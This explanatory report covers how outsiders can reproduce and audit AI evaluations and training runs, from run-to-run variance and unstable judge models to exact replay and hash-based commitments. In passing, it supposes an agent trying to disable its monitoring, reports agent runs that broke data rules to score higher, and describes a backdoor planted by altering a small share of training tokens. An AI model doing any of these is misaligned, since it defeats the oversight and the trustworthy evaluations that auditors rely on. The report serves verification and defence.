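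Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence between runs but did not prevent it. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 with random sampling and at token 56 at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two temperature-zero runs in which the agent had to change how the Django web framework handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then the agent wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

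Results on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an office task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of a coding agent five times. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. The overall score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Agents that solve nearly every task should vary less, since few of their tasks are borderline.

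Random variation can also hide differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. In comparisons using three runs of each combination, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

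### Memory limits can change the score

Some differences between runs aren't random. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Each task in the test has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

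Anthropic then ran the test under six resource settings, with the same Claude model and the same tasks. At the strictest setting, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. That rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

The success rate hardly changed as memory rose to three times the recommended amount, because most of the agents that crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Above that, the success rate rose by almost four points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let agents use approaches that were impossible with less, such as installing large software packages. The success rate was six points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

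On one task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science software. If the container has little memory, it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects both the overall scores and which model does better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this properly.

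Safety claims often rest on a model failing a task, such as one in a hacking test. Tight limits in the test setup can cause such failures and make a model look safer than it is. A developer and an auditor could report scores six points apart without either making a mistake if their limits differed, and repeating the test many times on the same machines wouldn't reveal why.

Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two limits should be close enough that scores are about the same at either. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt differences of less than three points between agents' scores unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench has since taken up the idea. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits the Anthropic study's author with devising the method for calibrating that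 version's resources.

### Judge models change their verdicts

Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge. For example, in a test of harmful requests, the judge may label each answer as a refusal or not. The judge's labels can vary between runs, just as the answers it grades can.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models on Google's cloud platform compare answers to the same prompts ten times at temperature zero. The platform reported the same version of each judge throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one test, while the least stable judge changed nearly 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5%. These changes were concentrated in close comparisons. Where Gemini's verdict changed at all, it changed about 40% of the time.

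Averaging again hid most of this variation. When Ayyagari used Gemini's verdicts to rank ten models, the set of top models was the same in all ten reruns, at every cutoff. With the less stable judges, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of all pairs of reruns. Switching judges could make a bigger difference. On a test scored from 1 to 10, some judges' average scores were about two points apart.

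Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable, though not always by much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from one to zero reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

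A judge model that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of two small judge models separately from their agreement with human ratings. If a judge consistently labels evasive but harmful answers as refusals, an auditor who reruns it will exactly reproduce the developer's incorrect refusal rate. To find such errors, the auditor needs people to grade a sample of the answers.

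### When the model is no longer available

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version as a judge, but the older version disappeared from the platform during the study, so Ayyagari had to drop the comparison. The platform also retired some of the models the judges were supposed to grade, and Ayyagari used their nearest successors instead.

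A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the name of each model they used but couldn't tell which build the provider was running. They point out that the build, load and request routing can change at any time, so such changes may have caused some of the variation they measured.

A developer can prevent this for its own models by keeping the weights (the numbers that define the trained model) and the serving software, and running them for an auditor on request. A judge model from another company is harder to preserve unless its weights can be downloaded, in which case the developer and the auditor can each keep a copy. If the evaluation used a hosted judge that no longer exists, the judge's stored verdicts are the only evidence of how it graded.

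### Scoring stored transcripts or generating new ones

Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool use and any reasoning. An auditor can rerun an evaluation by scoring the developer's stored transcripts again or by having the model produce new ones. Only the first method can easily reproduce the original result exactly.

In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's task, each agent had to improve a program that trains a model to predict flight delays. When the researchers retrained the model from a finished program, the score changed by at most about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. When an agent wrote a new program under the same settings, the typical standard deviation of the score was 0.0107, more than 50 times as large.

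If the scorer is a deterministic program, the auditor should get exactly the developer's scores from the stored transcripts. Any difference points to a wrong setting, a bug or an altered file. If the scorer is a judge model, the auditor can recompute the overall rate from its stored verdicts, then run the judge again and have people read the cases where the verdict changed. The auditor can also run a judge with downloadable weights in a batch-invariant mode.

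The transcript alone may not be enough to verify an evaluation's result. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the reservation is in the database, so the developer has to save the final state of the database too.

If an auditor regrades the developer's transcripts and gets exactly the same scores, that shows the developer graded them as reported, but not that they came from the released model or that the developer kept the ones with bad results. Generating new transcripts is a better test of how the model behaves, but the auditor then has to decide how much the results may differ from the reported ones.

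*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. "Consistent" allows for statistical variation. For steps that nobody can repeat exactly, the paper recommends securely releasing the original outputs, which would let an auditor do both kinds of rerun.

### How much may the results differ?

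Suppose a safety test has 500 items, and the model fails each one independently with a probability of 2%. With n items and failure probability p, the expected number of failures and its standard deviation are

mean = np = 500 × 0.02 = 10

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √9.8 ≈ 3.1

A rerun would give exactly 10 failures only about one time in eight. About 96% of reruns would give between 4 and 16, so a result of 6 or 14 failures is consistent with a 2% failure rate.

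The developer's own count varies just as much, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.1, or about 4.4. Around 9% of pairs would differ by at least eight failures. If the developer had 6 failures and the auditor had 14, the gap would not show that the model is more than twice as dangerous as reported. If the developer had 10 and the auditor had 25, chance would be a poor explanation.

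The auditor shouldn't expect the same items to fail in both runs, either. If each of the 500 items has the same 2% chance of failing, an average of 500 × 0.02², or 0.2, will fail in both. Real items differ in difficulty, so the overlap is usually larger. In the extreme case, the same ten items always fail and the other 490 never do, so every run has exactly ten failures. As long as items fail independently, unequal difficulty can only reduce the variation in the number of failures between runs.

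A shared cause can increase the difference between two runs. If a server problem cuts off 50 answers halfway and the judge counts them all as failures, the total will be far outside the expected range. The auditor should therefore compare the results item by item as well as in total, since a group of failures with similar transcripts often has a single cause.

Averaging ten runs of the 500 items reduces the standard deviation of the measured failure rate from 0.63 to 0.20 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for the coding agents they tested, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. But more runs can't correct for a different judge or memory limit, because these shift every run in the same direction.

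### What evaluators should record

Nine governments and the EU belong to a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now goes by the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), advises keeping the judge's logs and full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the commit of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, and the sampling and scoring settings. They should label each log as a trial run or a final one, which makes it harder to pass off the best of several attempts as the only one.

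The document warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, and recommends running each item several times. It also notes that the same model's abilities can differ between providers, for example because one stores the weights at lower precision. Evaluators should start with a small trial and investigate if the results are far from published ones.

This advice is mainly for tests of what a model can do. The document does not cover tests of safeguards (including refusal tests), tests of agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave, though many safety claims depend on them. Much of the advice still applies to these tests, but for agents the evaluator should also record the time and memory limits.

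### When exact replay still matters

Statistical agreement doesn't help much when a claim concerns a single transcript. Suppose an agent tried to switch off its monitoring software in one of 10,000 runs. If the true rate is one in 10,000, an auditor who generates 10,000 new transcripts still has a 37% chance of seeing no attempts. An auditor who saw none couldn't conclude that the original transcript was fake or that the problem had gone away.

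Rare behaviour can also distort a result. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. At that rate, someone who repeated the experiment with three runs would have a 91% chance of seeing no rule-breaking.

With an exact replay, an auditor can check whether the model produced the transcript. The auditor gives the model the stored prompt and random seed, then compares the output with the transcript token by token. Whenever the agent used a tool, the auditor supplies the stored reply instead of running the tool again, so a changed website can't affect the result.

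Xin and colleagues have shown that the model's part of an evaluation can be rerun to the same result. For each of three models, Detent reproduced 512 out of 512 randomly sampled answers bit for bit when other requests shared the batch. In SGLang's deterministic mode, answers changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method. A replay with Detent must still use the same model, software build, type and number of GPUs, and internal settings as the original.

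The developer also has to use such a mode in the original run. If the transcript came from an ordinary server, the auditor would need to recreate the batches it was processed in, and few developers are likely to have recorded them. The auditor can still give the model the transcript up to the step before the dangerous action and generate 1,000 continuations. If the model takes the action in 30 of them, the original is believable, and the auditor knows roughly how often the model does so in that situation. If the model never takes the action, the original could still be genuine.

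## How often have reruns succeeded where people tried?

An exact replay of an evaluation or training run works only if the developer used suitable software in the original run. Gensyn, a company that builds tools for checking AI computations, has prepared one whole training run for replay. Several other projects publish their data and code, but hardly anyone has tested whether outsiders can rebuild the datasets. Most of the measured success rates come from notebooks, research scripts and software packages, and they range from 4% to about 90%.

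### A training run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model. According to *OPEN-1B*, training took 80,957 steps and 400 billion tokens on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. In each step, the model reads a batch of text and the software computes a gradient, which contains one adjustment for every parameter. Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every hundredth step. An outsider should be able to repeat any step on one ordinary machine and get the same bits.

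A replay needs the same text in the same order. An ordinary data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs, can change the order when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B's text forms a single stream that depends only on the dataset and a seed. One random generator picks which of four sources supplies the next document, and other generators set the order of each source's files and of the documents in each file. The loader joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. It divides each window's number by the number of GPUs, and the remainder is the number of the GPU that gets the window. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 when there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 when there are eight, but its text and its place in training stay the same.

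The additions have a fixed order too. For most of the run, each step had 288 small batches, six per GPU. The software adds up the six gradients on each GPU, then the totals of the eight GPUs in each machine, and finally the totals of the six machines. If A to F are the machines' totals, the last sum is

((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F)

An auditor with one device processes all 288 batches in sequence and groups the additions the same way, so every rounding comes out the same.

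Chips can also give different results when they run operations in the same order. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, makes all chips follow one convention, usually that of the least capable chip.

At every step of the original run, the software hashed each GPU's text, parameters and gradients, along with the running averages that determine the size of the next update. An auditor replays a step and compares the hashes. To check step 12,345, the auditor would probably have to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. At the speed Gensyn measured on one eight-GPU machine, that check would take a single H100 about 11 hours, and replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years.

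Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check different steps. They would have to coordinate. If volunteers made 80,957 checks but each picked a step at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked, and undisclosed text in any of them would go unnoticed.

The method has passed one test in practice. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart began from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps from the previous segment. Gensyn used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restarts had not changed anything. But those steps ran on the same kind of machine both times, so they don't test the harder claim that a different chip gives the same bits. *OPEN-1B* reports no completed audit by outsiders.

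### What exact replay costs

On six machines, Gensyn's software processed 217,500 tokens per second without hashing. A well-optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, processed 1,136,000, so reproducible training was about five times slower. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, Gensyn's speed fell to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

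A developer with better equipment might see a larger gap, because the PyTorch version lost more of its speed to the slow network between the six machines. On a single machine, it was 6.8 times as fast as Gensyn's software even without hashing.

Gensyn also had to use 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculations to keep the gap this small. With 16-bit numbers, its software was almost nine times slower than PyTorch on six machines. The 8-bit model was slightly worse at predicting text than the 16-bit PyTorch version. Gensyn had the budget for only a tenth of the tokens used to train OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

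### What the replay leaves out

Gensyn's audit starts with datasets that other people had already filtered. About 80% of the text came from two public collections of web pages, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Gensyn relied on their makers to remove junk and duplicates, and added only three simple filters of its own. Auditors can confirm which documents the model trained on and search them for hazardous text or test questions, but they can't use the replay to confirm that the makers of DCLM-Baseline applied the filters they described.

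*OPEN-1B* argues that a replay can expose a backdoor created with undisclosed data. That is right if auditors cover every step. But the public datasets may already have contained poisoned pages, and a replay would reproduce those pages, just as a rerun from a vandalised Wikipedia snapshot would reproduce the vandalism.

The paper also describes RepOps as proprietary. If auditors can't read its code, they have to trust its arithmetic, because an error or hidden change in the library would affect both the original run and the replay. A second library, written independently to the same rules, would be a better check.

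Gensyn stands to profit from verification. It is building a market where people can buy computing power from strangers, and *Verde* is meant to let buyers check the work. In December 2025, Gensyn began selling a token for payments on its network. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an outside audit, though the published hashes make Gensyn's main claim unusually easy to test.

### Keeping the order without keeping every bit

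Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. Its engineers could restart training from a checkpoint and get identical results, because the software was deterministic and each batch depended only on the step number. Google didn't release the dataset, so outsiders couldn't repeat this.

Replays on different hardware began with smaller models. In 2024, *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* described exact replays of training across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The largest model had 117 million parameters, about a fourteenth of Open-1B's size.

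Fixing only the order of the data takes much less computation and is enough to record what text a model saw and when. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source data loader that does this. It splits the data into a fixed number of lanes, each of which produces the same sequence however many GPUs share the work. The researchers resumed training a billion-parameter model on different numbers of GPUs. With a standard loader, the path of the model's error depended on the number of GPUs. With Zephon, the batch hashes were identical and the error paths overlapped.

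Developers can also prepare and store all the batches in advance. Böther and colleagues consider this too expensive, because developers often change a filter during their experiments and would have to prepare petabytes of data again each time. For video, it isn't feasible. But an auditor only needs the batches from the runs that produced the released model. For text these are small, about 24 terabytes for six trillion tokens.

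Without either precaution, even the people who trained a model may not know exactly which documents they used. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which the training documents depended on the order of the files and the number of parallel processes. Using the dataset also required NVIDIA's permission. The researchers therefore retrained their models on a public dataset so that others could at least repeat the comparison.

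### What open projects publish

Many open projects release enough documentation for a rebuild to look possible. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 language-model releases against published criteria. All 14 releases they classed as open source got credit for replicable training data and accessible training code. None of the 27 weights-only releases did. But they judged only the documentation and didn't try to rebuild anything.

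In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of English text, or on a version of it without near-duplicates. They released 154 checkpoints per model and a script that recreates every training batch. The script matters because training stopped at 300 billion tokens, while the full Pile has 334 billion. Anyone who assumed that the models were trained on the whole Pile would be wrong about a tenth of it.

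Even so, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters because of a possible mismatch between that model's checkpoints and the order of the data. The Pile has also become harder to get. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that the copy its researchers could get lacked five parts, including the book collection Books3. Biderman and colleagues' ready-made token files avoid that problem as long as someone hosts them.

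The Allen Institute for AI released the tokens its OLMo 3 base models trained on, along with the larger pools of cleaned text those tokens came from, the data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and logs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). An auditor can search the tokens or use the pools to repeat the mixing. Repeating the cleaning would also require the raw pages.

Training the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. If Gensyn's fivefold slowdown applied, a reproducible run would cost about $14 million.

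### How a fixed pipeline left test questions in Marin's data

The Marin project records its failed attempts as well as its successes. Its account of training a 32-billion-parameter model includes two hardware changes, an architecture change at step 80,000, and a safeguard against unstable updates that someone accidentally switched off for a few thousand steps. A faithful rerun would have to switch off the safeguard for the same steps.

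The account also describes a leak that, like the overlaps in GPT-3's training data, a rerun of the corrected code would not have revealed. Late in training, Marin added a bundle of maths data that contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its engineers had already changed the preprocessing code to drop the file with those questions, but training used a copy of the dataset from before the change that was still on the cluster.

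The leak didn't raise the model's GSM8K score. With one common prompt format, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The leaked questions were in another format, and Marin concluded that the model had come to assign a low probability to the usual one. Marin discarded this phase of training and repeated it from an earlier checkpoint with different maths data.

Marin found a second problem in its shuffle, which was perfectly repeatable. For a dataset with N blocks, the software computed the position of block x as

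p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where a and N have no common factor. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, blocks 0, 1, 2 and 3 go to positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, and block 4 goes to position 2. This is cheap and needs no stored list, but an unlucky choice of a can leave long stretches of similar data together. The training error shifted suddenly near step 190,000 although nobody had changed the mix. Marin switched to a more thorough method that is just as repeatable.

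Retrospectives like this one are useful guides, but an auditor should prefer the logs. Marin warns that it wrote its account of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model after the run and may have made small mistakes.

The Swiss project Apertus retroactively respects robots.txt files, in which website owners list what crawlers may not collect (*Apertus*, 2025). Repeating the filtering with today's files would probably remove more pages, so a rebuild needs the files as they were. For the project's newer models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) points to a list of downloadable datasets with reproducible versions, which auditors can use without repeating the filtering.

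| Project | What outsiders can get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Token files, a script for the batches, 154 checkpoints per model | Read the contents of any batch |
| OLMo 3 | Training tokens, cleaned source text, data code, checkpoints | Search the training data and repeat the mixing |
| Marin 32B | Code, data, logs and an account of failed attempts | Trace changes during training |
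| Apertus 1.5 | Versioned datasets, training code, checkpoints | Search the training data |
| Open-1B | Full dataset, code, frequent checkpoints, a hash per step | Replay any training step bit for bit |

### Attempts to rebuild a training corpus

There seems to be no published case in which outsiders rebuilt a large training corpus from raw web pages and compared its hashes with the original's. The best-known attempt, *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tried to recreate the training data of Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA. It worked from Meta's description, which gave each of the seven data sources about a paragraph, and had no original to compare with because Meta didn't publish the data.

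The largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta used five snapshots from 2017 to 2020 but didn't name them. Weber and colleagues chose five from 2019 to 2023, so at least three of theirs can't have been in the original. Meta also filtered the pages with a classifier but didn't give its details. Weber and colleagues trained their own and chose a cutoff that left about as much text as Meta had reported, so the similar size isn't evidence that the two datasets contain the same pages.

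Other sources differed for ordinary reasons. Meta used copies of Wikipedia from summer 2022, while Weber and colleagues used one from March 2023. They initially included Books3 but later took it down because of copyright problems. The finished dataset had about 1.2 trillion tokens.

Weber and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the new data. It scored 4.1 points below LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model on one set of benchmarks. They suspect that the data differed slightly from Meta's, but they also had to train on older chips with a less suitable number format. The result doesn't show which of these lowered the score, and a matching score wouldn't have shown that the datasets matched.

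A later experiment makes that last point well. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo-2-1B from scratch on its published data but deliberately altered 1.8% of the tokens. They found only a minimal change in the model's overall performance. Yet one of their alterations planted a backdoor, and when a prompt contained the trigger, the model revealed much more of its prompts than it otherwise did. (The experiment also shows that outsiders can train a working model from the OLMo release, although they didn't attempt an exact copy.)

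Hosted copies of public datasets can be checked with less work by measuring them again. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* repeats earlier measurements of formatting marks in several collections. New samples of C4, FineWeb and DCLM matched the old results, but in a sample of PDF text from Dolma 3, the training data for OLMo 3, the figure for one style of heading fell from 33.3 to 20.2. This check can reveal a large change, but two datasets can have the same averages and still differ in thousands of documents.

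### Notebooks and research scripts

People have tested research code in bulk, so it gives a better idea of how often reruns fail. Many scientists work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine blocks of code with their saved results. In 2019, Pimentel and colleagues tried to run more than 860,000 public notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic and colleagues, 2021) reports that 208,323 of them, or 24%, finished without an error. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) reports that 4% gave the same results as the saved ones.

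One cause of failed reruns is specific to notebooks, where users can run the blocks in any order, so the saved results may come from an order that nobody wrote down. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes a follow-up that tried different orders and raised the share of reproducible notebooks from 4.9% to 15%.

Notebooks behind published papers don't do much better. Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, followed a large group of them through each stage of a rerun:

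| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Written in Python | 8,160 |
| Listed the software they needed in a standard file | 4,169 |
| All of that software could still be installed | 2,684 |
| Ran without errors | 396 |
| Gave identical results | 245 |

Of the notebooks that listed their software, 6% gave identical results when rerun. Most of the others failed because software was missing or the notebook crashed, which an auditor would notice immediately. Among the notebooks that ran to the end, 62% gave identical results. The remaining 38% are more worrying, because they ran normally but gave different results.

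Trisovic and colleagues tested about 9,000 scripts written in the statistics language R from Harvard Dataverse, where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. They ran the scripts in a clean environment, and 74% failed. 56% still failed after a program fixed common problems, such as missing libraries and file locations that existed only on the author's computer. These mistakes are easy to make in a data pipeline too, particularly in the steps that people run by hand.

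AI research has a better record, at least for highly cited papers. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited studies and excluded eight because they couldn't realistically get the data or hardware. They fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five. Success was strongly associated with published code and data. An auditor of a leading developer would have the same problem getting data or hardware unless the developer provided access.

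### Software builds

The most encouraging rates come from software packages, which a computer builds from source code. The Nix system builds each package from a recipe that lists the exact software the package depends on, and it identifies the recipe by a hash. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka et al., 2025) reports rebuilding about 710,000 packages from versions of the Nix collection from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% built successfully. Between 69% and 91% matched the original bit for bit, depending on the version, and the rate tended to be higher for newer versions.

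The gap between the two rates shows how often builds with the same recipe hash differ. Even in a good year, about 9% of packages differed. *Nix* (2026) suggests calling such builds "repeatable" rather than reproducible. Harmless build dates inside the finished files account for about 15% of the mismatches.

### How far these rates carry over to AI datasets

A large developer's pipeline would probably rerun successfully more often than the notebooks did. Many of the notebooks on GitHub were class exercises or prototypes that nobody expected to run again. A pipeline that made a training dataset ran successfully at least once, and its owners usually need it to run again on new data.

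The Nix rates are probably the best guide for steps that only copy, compare or rearrange text, if the developer has stored the inputs and pinned the software. They are too high for steps that score documents on a GPU or use another company's model to rewrite them. They also don't cover fetching web pages again, and Idahl and colleagues recovered the exact text of only 5% of pages that way.

Even a high rate per step can mean a low rate for a whole pipeline. Suppose each step has a 91% chance of giving the same bits, independently of the others. If an auditor runs a chain of 50 steps from start to finish, the chance that all of them match is

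0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. At 99% per step, it is about 61%. Real failures aren't independent, since one unpinned library can affect many steps, but long chains clearly need a very high rate per step.

If the developer has stored the intermediate outputs, the auditor can test each step separately. At 91%, about 45 or 46 of the 50 steps would match, and the auditor could concentrate on the few that didn't.

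Developers can also find the faulty steps before an auditor does. Volunteers regularly test whether the packages on one of the Nix project's installation images can be rebuilt exactly. Malka and colleagues found that these packages had a significantly higher and steadier success rate than the collection as a whole. They think the testing is the likely reason, though they didn't study the link in detail. *Lila* (2026) presents a system for spreading such tests across many independent machines. An AI developer could similarly rerun a few pipeline steps on empty storage every week and compare the hashes, while the people who wrote the steps are still around to fix them.

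## What can an outsider check without rerunning everything?

Repeating a large training run costs an auditor about as much as it cost the developer. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that reran everything would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Outsiders therefore need cheaper evidence. The main kinds form a rough ladder, on which the higher rungs usually show more and cost more:

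| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What the developer recorded, and when | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Commitment | That the data haven't changed since a certain date | What the data contain |
| Stored copy | What the data contain | How the records got there |
| Rerun of sampled steps | That the described process gives the stored output for those steps | Everything outside the sample |
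| Full rerun | That the described process gives all of the stored output | Whether the inputs were genuine |
| Cryptographic proof | That a precisely specified computation was correct, even if the data stay secret | Everything outside the specification |

A commitment is a hash that the developer hands over or publishes early, so that nobody can later swap the data unnoticed. The higher rungs depend on it, because a proof about a dataset is of little use if the developer can still choose which dataset it refers to.

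### Logs that are hard to rewrite

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that developers keep one chronological log in which tampering leaves traces. For training data, the log would list the sources, their licences, the filtering and deduplication rules, and the resulting dataset versions. It would also record who approved the training run and who granted exceptions. A manifest might show that a filter ran with a threshold of 0.5, but the log could show that someone asked for a stricter one and was overruled. Ojewale and colleagues have released a Python library that adds this kind of logging to existing workflows.

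A common way to expose tampering is to chain the entries together. The hash of entry t also covers the hash before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Changing entry 12 changes h₁₂ and every later hash. The developer could still recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash.

A chain like this would help with evaluations. If the developer logs the start of every run, it can't later delete the three worst of ten runs without leaving a gap. But an outsider can't use the chain to detect a run that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when written.

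### How one hash can cover millions of records

One hash of a whole dataset is enough for a commitment, but then an auditor who wants to check a single record has to hash everything. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose a dataset has eight records, A to H. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)

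h_ABCD = H(h_AB, h_CD)

root = H(h_ABCD, h_EFGH)

The auditor holds only the root and asks for record C. The developer sends C along with h_D, h_AB and h_EFGH. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, C was in the committed dataset. To fake a record, the developer would have to find different data with the same hash, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-256.

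Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Open-1B's training dataset has 332.2 million documents, according to *OPEN-1B*, so proving that the dataset contains a given document would take 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) hash each record together with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. They want developers to publish the root before training starts, along with hashes of the starting model and the training rules. The timing is important because a root published only after a regulator has asked about hazardous text could belong to a dataset that the developer has since cleaned.

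The proof for record C also reveals h_D. Anyone who guesses the text of D can hash it and confirm that D is in the dataset. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Hash trees are much better at showing that a record is present than that it is absent, and safety claims are mostly about absence. If the records are sorted by hash, the developer can prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring records it would have to fall between. However, this rules out only exact copies, so somebody has to search the data to find out whether it contains hazardous text.

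### Is a stored copy enough?

Open-1B's training dataset has 450.5 billion tokens, which take up about 1.8 terabytes at four bytes each, so a copy fits on one ordinary disk. A full rerun also needs the raw pages, which would take up about 330 terabytes if the crawl had ten pages of 100 kilobytes each for every document that ended up in a dataset of this size.

A developer could therefore argue that the auditor should use the stored dataset and skip the rerun. For claims about what the data contain, I think this is right in nearly every case, because the auditor can search the stored copy directly and a rerun would at best produce the same files.

 

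The stored copy is also enough to check many filters. A filter that judges each document separately is idempotent in the mathematical sense, so applying it to its own output should remove nothing. An auditor can run the developer's blocklist on the stored dataset, and if 500 documents drop out, either the developer never applied the filter or someone added documents afterwards. With a classifier, a few documents close to the cutoff may also drop out because of rounding. The same test works for near-duplicate removal if the auditor uses the original hash functions.

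A rerun can expose edits that this test misses. Suppose an employee adds 250 poisoned documents after filtering, and none of them contains a blocklisted term. Reapplying the filter doesn't remove them, and a search finds them only if the auditor knows what to look for. A rerun from the raw pages produces a dataset without them. The auditor can then compare the two lists of document hashes, about 11 gigabytes each, and read the 250 documents that appear only in the original dataset. The best argument for rerunning a pipeline is that it can expose such edits even when nobody suspects them.

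A rerun also reveals missing records, such as test items that the developer dropped.

Innocent differences make the comparison harder, because rounding alone could move more than 250 documents across a filter's cutoff. The auditor can still tell these documents from the employee's, because they are in the raw snapshot and have scores near the cutoff, while the employee's documents aren't in the snapshot. But a rerun can't expose documents that an attacker put on a website before the crawl.

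### The security case against extra copies

Any copy of the data can be stolen, and a raw snapshot is particularly sensitive because it still contains everything the safety filter removed. A thief who also had the list of removed documents could use it to pick out the texts on biological weapons. Training data and model weights are also trade secrets.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to manage training data. The proposed checks require the developer's checkpoints, and the paper notes that verifiers would have to decrypt the weights even if the developer encrypted them before sending. It suggests that the trust do the checking in-house or hire outsiders who are legally bound to secrecy.

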